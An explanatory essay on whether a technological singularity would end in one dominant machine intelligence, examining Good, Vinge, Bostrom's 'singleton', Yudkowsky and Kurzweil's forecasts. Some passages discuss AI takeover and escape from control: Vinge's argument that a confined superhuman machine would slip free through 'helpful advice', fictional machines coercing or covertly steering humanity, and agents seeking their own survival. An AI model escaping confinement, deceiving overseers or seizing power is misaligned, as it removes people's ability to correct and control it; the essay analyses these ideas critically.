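# Would a machine singularity end in one dominant intelligence, and would it need a human-like mind to control humanity?

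## What does the prediction of a single dominant machine intelligence say?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people cause change fast enough to transform human affairs. Writers disagree about when it might come, whether it will come at all, and whether the world beyond it must be unpredictable. Some also predict that one machine, or one network of machines, will become more powerful than any combination of rivals and control the world from then on, perhaps without a human-like mind. This is a separate claim that needs its own premises, and the earliest statements of the singularity idea do not include it.

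### From von Neumann to Good

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and electronic computing, died in February 1957. A year later, in the memoir *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The memoir covers this idea in only one sentence, which is Ulam's paraphrase and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

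In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite; e^(1/z) has one at z = 0 when z ranges over the complex numbers. Ulam did not explain whether von Neumann meant the phrase that exactly. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who later popularized the word "singularity", presented it as an analogy in a talk on why he had chosen it, and noted that nothing need become infinite (Vinge, 2005).

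The machine came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His central argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
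2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", and his reasoning is sound for one round. If people built the best machine they could, and that machine designs better than people do, it should be able to design something better than itself. The same holds for its successor. But this reasoning doesn't establish how large the gains are or how long each round takes. Suppose each gain were half the size of the one before. The machines would improve forever, but their total improvement would never reach twice the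 first gain. For an explosion, Good needed the further premise that gains do not shrink in this way, and he did not supply it.

The question of control comes up in Good's argument only in the proviso about docility. Vinge (1993) noticed how little Good developed this point, remarking in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

The argument also has no premise about how many ultraintelligent machines there will be. The word "first" gives only their order of arrival. Neither Good nor Turing singled out one machine as the ruler. In his summary of the paper, Good referred to later machines in the plural and expected ultraintelligent machines, also in the plural, to design all of them. In 1951, Turing had written that he expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and "the machines" to take control at some stage (reprinted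 in Muehlhauser, 2012).

That picture owes more to fiction. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), humanity lives underground in separate cells, and one worldwide Machine feeds, houses and connects everybody until it breaks down. Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) has four regional Machines that run the world economy and steer people, for their own good, without telling them. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and coerces the world by threatening to use nuclear missiles. Only Jones's novel describes a seizure of power in the ordinary sense, and even there the ruler starts out as two machines. People in Forster's story depend on the Machine because they have forgotten how to live without it, not because it outwitted them.

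### What a singleton is

The precise term for this end state is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) applied the term to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and he did not frame it around machines. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

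Many arrangements could be a singleton, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a "transcending upload". A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A transcending upload is a human mind that someone has copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent.

Bostrom also allowed for singletons with nobody in charge. One could arise if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same values. Another could arise from a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted such a code and can check on one another, the rest benefit from joining. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate action across the whole of society, Bostrom counted the result as a single agency.

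A singleton need not be monolithic either. It may contain any number of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly ever notice it. The popular image of a computer giving everyone orders covers only a small part of these possibilities, so a person could expect a singleton without expecting a machine ruler.

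Connecting this prediction to Good's argument requires the further step of a general AI forming a singleton after an intelligence explosion. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes this as a possibility and says that a world government with enough surveillance and mind control could also form one. The outcome could instead be multipolar, with several powerful agents remaining and none able to overrule the rest. Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not eventually form some kind of singleton.

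Popular versions of the prediction often describe the winning machine as nearly omnipotent. Taken literally, that description doesn't help, because no machine escapes the laws of physics and nobody knows how close to those limits it would have to come. Bostrom's test instead compares the machine with others, and it qualifies if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. For example, he says that a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Its armies, laws and tax revenue might still be exactly the same as in a universe where it was alone.

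The power in question is relative to all rivals. A machine a million times as capable as any person would not be a singleton if an equally capable machine had other aims, while a much less capable machine might be one if nobody else could resist it. Bostrom later used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the lead that would put a project in this position, meaning a lead large enough to let it achieve complete world domination, though it might choose not to.

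### Several things called "the singularity"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "singularity". In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, complained on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog that people were treating three schools of thought as one. He attributed a modest core claim and a strong claim to each school.

Yudkowsky placed the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the accelerating-change school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. The core claim of Vinge's event-horizon school is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because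 a person would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it will do. Yudkowsky put himself with Good in the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, since intelligence produces technology. Its strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

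On his account, the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon school holds that such a forecast is impossible. The intelligence-explosion school considers it too slow, because it expects progress to outpace the trend once the designers themselves run at the speed of transistors.

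Bostrom had divided the meaning of "singularity" differently in 1998, into verticality (extremely rapid technological development), superintelligence (the creation of minds beyond the human level) and unpredictability (a point past which people can foresee almost nothing). Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether, if change turned out to be vertical and to produce superintelligence but was perfectly foreseeable, we should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He also disliked making unpredictability part of the definition, because if nobody can know anything about the world afterwards, nobody has a reason to try to steer towards a better version of it.

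The forecast of a single ruler has a similar problem. "One system will control the world" is a rather specific claim about life after the singularity, and anyone who holds the strong event-horizon view cannot consistently make it.

Vinge did not claim that a single machine intelligence would dominate. In a mailing-list debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he reduced his position to two points. He held that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the progress it brings would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He wrote that the form of the world that followed was "not at all specified or restricted". The economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped to make the thesis more precise, answered "Uncle" and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhuman minds.

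Later authors have mostly used only one of the meanings. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad attacks a version about growth alone, which he states as the claim that self-improving artificial agents will soon be smarter than an average person by several factors of ten. Bostrom instead set aside the "miscellaneous notions" that go under the name of the singularity at the start of *Superintelligence*. Growth, foresight and rule by one agency are different subjects, and evidence about one may not bear on the others.

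### Five links that can fail separately

The full prediction, with a network in control and no human-like mind required, is a chain of five claims.

1. **Improvement explodes.** AI helps to build its successor, which helps to build the next; this loop is recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is the dramatic acceleration that follows if the loop is strong enough. Whether it is depends on the returns to research effort, a measure of whether added research labour outruns the growing difficulty of new ideas. Above 1, fully automated progress speeds up.
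2. **The leader stays ahead.** The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, known as takeoff, may be fast or slow. It may also be local, confined to one project, or global, spread across the whole economy. A single winner needs something close to a local takeoff, or some other means of holding rivals back.
3. **A network can act as one.** If the winner consists of many machines or many copies, they must pursue one policy and keep to it.
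4. **Control needs no human-like mind.** "Human-like" covers four separate things: conscious experience, human motives, human ways of reasoning, and an understanding of people. A machine might lack some of these and have others. Two ideas bear on the motives. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.
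5. **Intelligence suffices for control.** Being better at thinking has to yield power over factories, armies, money and people, against resistance.

If each of these five links had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These numbers are invented, and the calculation somewhat understates the probability of a singleton because some versions of the prediction skip a link. A single compact system has no network to hold together, and a singleton could emerge slowly, by treaty or conquest, without an intelligence explosion. Still, people can easily mistake an argument for one link for an argument for the whole chain, most often when the argument is about the explosion or the lasting lead.

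A forecaster can be entirely convinced that an intelligence explosion will happen and still predict a multipolar outcome without contradicting herself. Suppose she expects three companies to automate their research, after which the capability of their systems doubles every three months instead of every two years. One company leads, and the other two trail it by three months because employees change jobs and rivals study each other's products. After two years, the leader's system is 256 times as capable as when it started, and the other two are at 128 times that starting level. All three are far more capable than human beings, but the leader is still only twice as capable as either rival, as it was at the outset. If capability can be added up at all, the two followers together match the leader.

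To change her mind, one would have to show that the gap widens, which it might. If the doubling time shrank to two weeks while the followers remained three months behind, the leader's advantage would grow from a factor of two to about ninety. But she could fairly ask why followers with superhuman machines of their own would still need three months to catch up.

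## What did Vinge argue?

Vernor Vinge made his fullest case in an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in Ohio in March 1993. The full text is in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first "fling" at the idea in print.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw superhuman intelligence as the essential part of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

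### Routes to superhuman intelligence

The essay has four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as one superhumanly intelligent entity
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human intellect

Of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge described, only the computer that wakes up does not involve people. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely much easier than pure AI, because it starts from a mind that already works. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and that the internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. He had hoped that amplification would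 also be safer, but he came to doubt it. Amplifying individuals could produce a "rather sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that evolved through millions of years of deadly competition.

Fifteen years later, Vinge (2008) gave five scenarios in *Signs of the singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He kept AI, amplification and biomedical improvement, and split the network route in two. In the Internet scenario, humanity and its networks, computers and databases become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the Digital Gaia scenario, the network of microprocessors embedded in ordinary objects becomes such a being without any human members. Digital Gaia is the closest Vinge came to a dominant network unlike any human mind, though he described how it might arise and did not say that it would rule.

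In a September 1998 post preserved by Finney and colleagues, Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. He put a very abrupt transition through finely distributed systems first. His second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its machines as a single superorganism. Vinge expected Metaman to arrive gently, and an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said it happened centuries ago.

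### Why he expected it to be fast

Vinge uses an analogy with evolution to argue that change would be fast. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. People can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expects machines that run such simulations much faster than people to bring a similar jump in speed.

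In the 2008 article, the jump takes "just a matter of hours" in a hard takeoff. Gizmodo quoted Vinge's two reasons for thinking this possible: the rise of humans among the animals, and malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. Neither is strong evidence for a change in hours. Slammer copied itself onto existing machines without becoming more intelligent, so it shows how fast a finished program can spread. The rise of humans was fast for evolution but still took many thousands of years.

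Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, read Vinge's argument as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer in the same discussion, answered that simulation might matter only above some threshold that computers had not yet reached. That is possible, but if so, the historical record gives no direct support for Vinge's timing.

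### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a different kind of mind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind that is sped up enormously. He doubted that even a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it any human insight, unless somebody cleverly rewired it first.

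A weakly superhuman machine would reach the same conclusions a person could, only sooner, so people could follow its reasoning if they had the time. A strongly superhuman machine might have thoughts that a person could never have, even with unlimited time. Vinge believed that most speculation assumed the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

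Hanson doubted that the gap between dogs and humans would recur between humans and superhuman minds. He argued that a goldfish can't understand people because it seems incapable of abstract understanding, whereas people have general language and can have almost anything explained to them in enough detail. Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this, and he relied on intuition.

### Why he thought confinement would fail

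I. J. Good had said that people could keep the machine under control only if it was docile. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, went further and argued that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being prisoners in their own houses, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

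The prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, so it does about 2,700 years of thinking in one of their days. A year of the prisoner's time takes about 32 seconds outside. Five years of planning would take less than three minutes, and might be finished before the masters had read the first message.

But the same ratio works against the prisoner. If a guard needs one minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost two years for the reply. A full day allows at most 1,440 such replies, spread over 2,700 years of the prisoner's time. The prisoner has plenty of time to think but gets facts about the guards and the locks as slowly as ever, and thought can't always make up for missing facts. The guards can also ignore the prisoner's advice. Vinge would presumably reply that a machine whose advice nobody follows is useless, and Drexler did want people to use the results. So the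 argument has real force when people act on the machine's advice, provided that the machine wants to get out. That is obvious for a person in a locked house, but it needs a separate argument for a machine.

Drexler's other option was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge answered that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machine. This part of the case against confinement therefore depends on his argument about competition.

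### Why he thought a ban would fail

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military and even artistic advantage that a law forbidding the advance merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

If two states are rivals, building the next system keeps each from falling behind if the other builds, and puts it ahead if the other holds back. Each therefore builds, although both might prefer that neither did.

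This works as long as the builder keeps the advantage. But Vinge also argued that nobody could confine a superhuman machine, and that it would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed this would see little point in building one first.

The argument still works because it is uncertain where the danger starts. Each earlier advance does bring an advantage, and Vinge expected the decisive one to surprise even the researchers, who would believe that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Governments could therefore reach the Singularity unknowingly by pursuing each advance for its benefits. His case is much weaker against a ban that every capable state joins and can verify, since there would be no "someone else" to get ahead. He asserted that progress would continue even then, but gave no separate reason why such an agreement could not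 hold.

In 1998 Vinge described the worst version of this race. Two states run military programmes, each convinced that whoever gets superintelligence first will win permanently, and they take bigger and bigger risks as the race comes down to its final hours. Vinge feared that everybody might die, but even in this case he did not predict that a victor would rule the world.

### How many minds would there be?

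Vinge didn't describe a single ruler after the singularity. He thought a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "society of mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made up of many simpler agents. Vinge expected some of the components to be very competent. They would exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows. Pieces of one ego could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand, so it is hard to say how many minds there would be.

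If a thousand such minds merged to design a power station and then separated into forty to build it, it wouldn't be obvious whether any had died or whether the forty were new. Vinge suggested that rules for telling self from other might be based on the bandwidth of the connection between them. The number of minds would then depend on how much bandwidth someone chose to require, and no choice would give the one true count. The system might contain three minds if a fairly slow link were enough to make two processes one mind, or nine hundred if only the fastest links counted.

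He developed this in an essay for the 1996 British national science fiction convention, using bacteria and business corporations as models. Bacteria compete, but they also pass genes to one another, so losers as well as winners often contribute to later solutions. Corporations merge and break up, and a losing company's knowledge can outlast it. Vinge imagined a worldwide system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which very large organisms form for some complex task and later split into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size. No one in this system needs to conquer anyone else, because the losers continue to take part.

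Others at the 1993 symposium did consider a single mind. In a workshop led by the roboticist Hans Moravec, participants discussed whether machine minds would remain individuals or merge into "one giant thought process", according to notes printed by NASA. Someone also suggested that such a collective might get bogged down like a bureaucracy.

A singleton could exist even if minds kept merging and splitting, because they might all be subject to the same lasting highest agency, much as a state outlasts its citizens. Vinge left open whether such an agency would exist.

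### Is the future unknowable?

The essay describes the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge said that events beyond it are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson recounts that he wanted the idea examined critically, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Bostrom, one of the thirteen, thought people could predict some things with reasonable confidence, for example that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if there were several independent competitors, economic reasoning would predict parts of their behaviour. Because people will build the first superintelligence,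 he expected it to have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. A list of the values its makers were likely to have would therefore give a list of likely futures, each with matter arranged to serve one of those values as fully as possible.

Bostrom allowed that a forecaster might know the goal and still be unable to work out which arrangement would serve it best, or to imagine what living under it would be like. His reply refutes the claim that nothing can be known, but the individual predictions are less secure, partly because "unless they make a serious mistake" is a big proviso. The economic reasoning also depends on competitors staying separate long enough to have interests of their own, and Vinge's merging minds might not stay separate that long.

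Finney argued more modestly that people might get a few simple things right about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything else. He compared this to a butterfly, which has no idea what people are doing but treats them as large animals to avoid, and is often correct.

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg warned that when people treat the Singularity as a passage to something wholly beyond the human, they tend to end discussion by declaring that nobody can predict anything, just as believers do with "It is the Will of God". His warning is a good reason to ask for an argument whenever somebody makes that claim, though it doesn't show that the claim is false.

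Vinge conceded some ground to Hanson, who was "mostly satisfied" that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and accepted his milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable". Vinge was still drawn to the strong claim, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the part of a superhuman mind that makes the decisions might not be much deeper than a person, while drawing on extraordinarily good "intuition" from the rest of the system.

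Taken literally, the strong claim that the outcome is unknowable rules out any forecast of who will be in charge, so Vinge can't hold it and also predict that humans will lose control. The milder claim doesn't contradict that prediction. A rabbit that could reason might be unable to say what people will do next year and still be sure that rabbits won't decide it.

But the rabbit can conclude only that it does not control people, because whether they control it depends on whether they take any interest in it. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the commentators, suggested that superintelligent machines might occupy a niche that humans do not care about, much as humans and bacteria share the Earth without either taking over the other's affairs. Vinge found this plausible, and added that people might not even recognize such a machine as intelligent. He can therefore consistently predict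 that humans would be unable to control superhuman minds. But to predict that those minds would control humanity, he would need to know something about what they want, which is what he claimed to know least about.

### The dates

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years. Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he knew that comparisons between computers and brains were uncertain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought machines would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of it.

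Vinge also said that if the Singularity was not going to happen, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. By 1998 he was more worried about software. He suggested, without claiming it was true, that the best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount, so a thousandfold increase would add only about ten such steps. In 2005 he still called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he considered it the most likely future that avoided catastrophe.

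As of October 2026, Vinge's forecast has about four years left to come true. Machines now outdo specialists at some intellectual tasks, but nobody has publicly shown one that surpasses people in every intellectual and creative dimension, which was his standard in 2007.

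## What did Kurzweil argue, and does it lead to a single ruler?

Like Vinge, Ray Kurzweil based his dates for the singularity largely on the improvement of computer hardware, but he added a general theory of why technology accelerates. He also expects people to merge with their machines. If he is right about the merger, it makes little sense to ask which machine will rule humanity, because no machine will be separate from humanity.

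### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage produces methods that help create the next, so progress speeds up. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on developing it, which increases the growth rate itself.

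Kurzweil thinks that each technological approach, or "paradigm", such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then rapidly, then levels off as it reaches its limits. A new paradigm then takes over, as transistors did when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which spanned five paradigms. By his count, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the next paradigm.

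Kurzweil's argument is weakest at the transition between paradigms. He argues that the approaching end of one paradigm creates pressure for research into the next. That gives engineers a reason to look for a replacement, but doesn't guarantee they will find one in time. For example, airliners became much faster when jets replaced propellers, but they have cruised at roughly the same speed since the 1960s.

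Kurzweil would answer that aircraft are the wrong kind of example. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) limited the law to information technologies, because storing or sending one bit takes so few resources. He mocked critics who asked why razors did not have eight blades by then, since razors are "not (yet)" an information technology. Narrowing the law this way protects it, but it then covers much of what he forecasts, including robots in the bloodstream, only if medicine and manufacturing become information technologies first.

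### What the equations yield

The 2001 essay has a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that computers add to W at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself:

dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀e^(kt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well, at a rate g, which multiplies the rate at which knowledge accumulates:

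dW/dt = ke^(gt)W, so W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

The exponent now grows exponentially, which makes the curve a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip. It simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly.)

Kurzweil also fitted a double exponential to his data, and on that curve the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

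The formula gives about 10^−5 for 1900 and 10^9.4 for 2000. It has no special feature at 2045, the year he places the singularity. The doubling time falls from about fourteen months in 2000 to about eight months in 2045, so computing power per dollar nearly triples in that year. The formula is a double exponential, which is finite on every date, unlike a function such as 1/(2045 − t), which goes to infinity in 2045.

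Kurzweil's curves never break down, and he says the growth rates "remain finite". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil, nevertheless says the rate of progress is the function that breaks down at his singularity.

Kurzweil's own figures can make it seem that progress would become infinite on a fixed date. In a question-and-answer text for his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that the fourteen years to 2014 would bring twenty years of progress at the year-2000 rate, and that the next seven would bring the same amount again. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that such reasoning soon becomes absurd. If each period were half as long as the one before, infinitely many of them would fit into 28 years and be over by 2028. But Kurzweil's stated assumption is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, the third period takes about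 four and a half years, and although later periods keep getting shorter, their total length grows without limit, so there is no final date.

Physical limits would stop Kurzweil's curve of computing power per dollar. If the curve continued to 2100, $1,000 would buy about 10^58 calculations per second, but he puts the limit for a two-pound computer at 10^42 if it stays cold and 10^50 if it runs hot. In 2001 he thought technology would not approach the physical limits this century, but by 2010 he expected it to reach them late in the century.

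### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil estimated that matching a human brain takes about 10^16 calculations per second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by 2020. He expected working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. Together, the hardware and the models would give machines human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

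The second date needs one more step, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs with page numbers. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 should buy 10^26 calculations per second, and the world should be spending at least $10^12 a year on computing. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each also come to 10^26. So:

(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^26 ÷ 10^26 = 10^9

Kurzweil predicted that the computers built in 2045 would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He judged that change profound enough to count as the singularity, so he set the date at that year.

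By Kurzweil's reckoning, the computers built each year would already equal all human brains in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts finds it unclear why that would not be disruptive enough, without the further billionfold increase he requires. On his 2001 curve, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by about seven years, and a threshold of a trillion would delay it by about as much. He has not always used the same multiplier. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045. His 2024 sequel to *The Singularity Is Near* keeps that date but gives a figure of a million for enhanced human intelligence.

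### Selected data and missing software

Kurzweil supports the law with a long list of milestones that come closer and closer together, from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion to the World Wide Web. The physicist Theodore Modis objected that the milestones are selected, and selection could produce the pattern. If a historian in 1900 had named the most important event of roughly a million years ago, then of a hundred thousand, ten thousand, a thousand and a hundred years ago, each gap would be a tenth of the one before, and history would seem to be accelerating towards 1900.

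Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists of events, most of them compiled by other people, that show the same acceleration. This makes it unlikely that he picked events to fit his argument. But if everyone remembers recent events in more detail than ancient ones, every list has the same bias, and using more lists doesn't help much.

Kurzweil's better evidence is data on measurable quantities, such as the price of reading one letter of DNA, which fell from ten dollars in 1990 to about a penny by 2005. The selection of data can be a problem here too. In *futurist predictions* (2022), Dan Luu looked at a chart of transistor size that Kurzweil had used to argue for double-exponential growth. The chart combined points from the silicon era with one much older point, which Luu thinks bent the fitted curve upwards. He adds that semiconductor engineers at the time widely expected the fastest growth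 to be temporary. His criticism weakens the case for double-exponential growth, but not the evidence that computing grew exponentially for decades.

A more basic objection is that computing power is not intelligence. Kurzweil agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the software would come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, because brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year and researchers quickly turned scans into working models. AI Impacts points out that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so even if both are exponential, the software could arrive much later than the hardware.

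Nobody had a working model of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s, and machines acquired much of their present ability in another way, which Kurzweil also mentioned in his 2001 essay. He expected computers to read and model written documents by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read all of the world's literature. He considered brain scanning "the most compelling scenario", but large language models are much closer to his other suggestion. He deserves credit for that suggestion, though his argument for the date relied on the brain models.

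### How the predictions have fared

Kurzweil made many dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), so people can check them. By his own count, 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", or 86% in total. He classed 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

Independent scores are much lower. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers gave 30% and 57%. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers judged 105 statements from the 2019 predictions and rated 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Luu scored a different list, from Wikipedia, at 7%.

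IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found the predictions hard to score because part of the disagreement is about what they meant. One prediction was that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil counts it as true because people carry phones in their pockets and wear music players as pins. Most readers in 1999 would not have understood it that way. He also counts a prediction as essentially correct if it came true a few years late, because he says he was forecasting decades, not years.

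Even the low scores are better than they look, because these were specific claims about a distant future, and random guesses would almost all have been wrong. Armstrong considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. But Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009, and the five that every assessor rejected were all about virtual presence or artificial touch. Luu found a similar problem with his claims about lifespans. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year. The actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

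Kurzweil has not given up his dates. In 2025, *Machines of Loving Grace* still described him as repeatedly claiming that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human being can do. That deadline is about three years away. His failed predictions about virtual reality and biology are weak evidence about that forecast, but they matter more for his predicted merger of humans and machines.

### The merger

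Kurzweil expects robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries. They would first keep people healthy, then provide virtual reality from inside the nervous system, connect brains directly to one another and extend human thought. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay roughly fixed while the artificial part doubled every year and came to predominate in the 2030s. Kurzweil expects this to happen through "a great many small steps", each of which looks harmless.

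If Kurzweil is right, humans gradually become the superhuman intelligence, so no separate machine ruler takes power from them. This applies only to people who merge with machines. Kurzweil writes that superhuman intelligences will seem like "transcendent servants" to biological humanity and will need only a trivial part of their power to satisfy its wishes. He also says that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion that they can pull the plug. People who stay unenhanced would therefore still face the question of control, because they could not understand or dismiss these servants, which would serve only as long as they wanted to. Kurzweil's answer for these people depends on the goodwill of minds that descend from human ones.

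Merging would not be enough to make the merged civilisation a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Two enhanced people could share all their knowledge and skills and still want the same piece of land. Some institution or common rule would have to settle the dispute and enforce the settlement, and Kurzweil does not predict one. A singleton could still develop, since direct communication between brains might make agreements easier to reach and check, and Bostrom allowed for singletons that arise from shared values with nobody in charge. Such a singleton would be a single ruler in his technical sense, made up of the people it ruled.

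### Does wide access prevent a single ruler?

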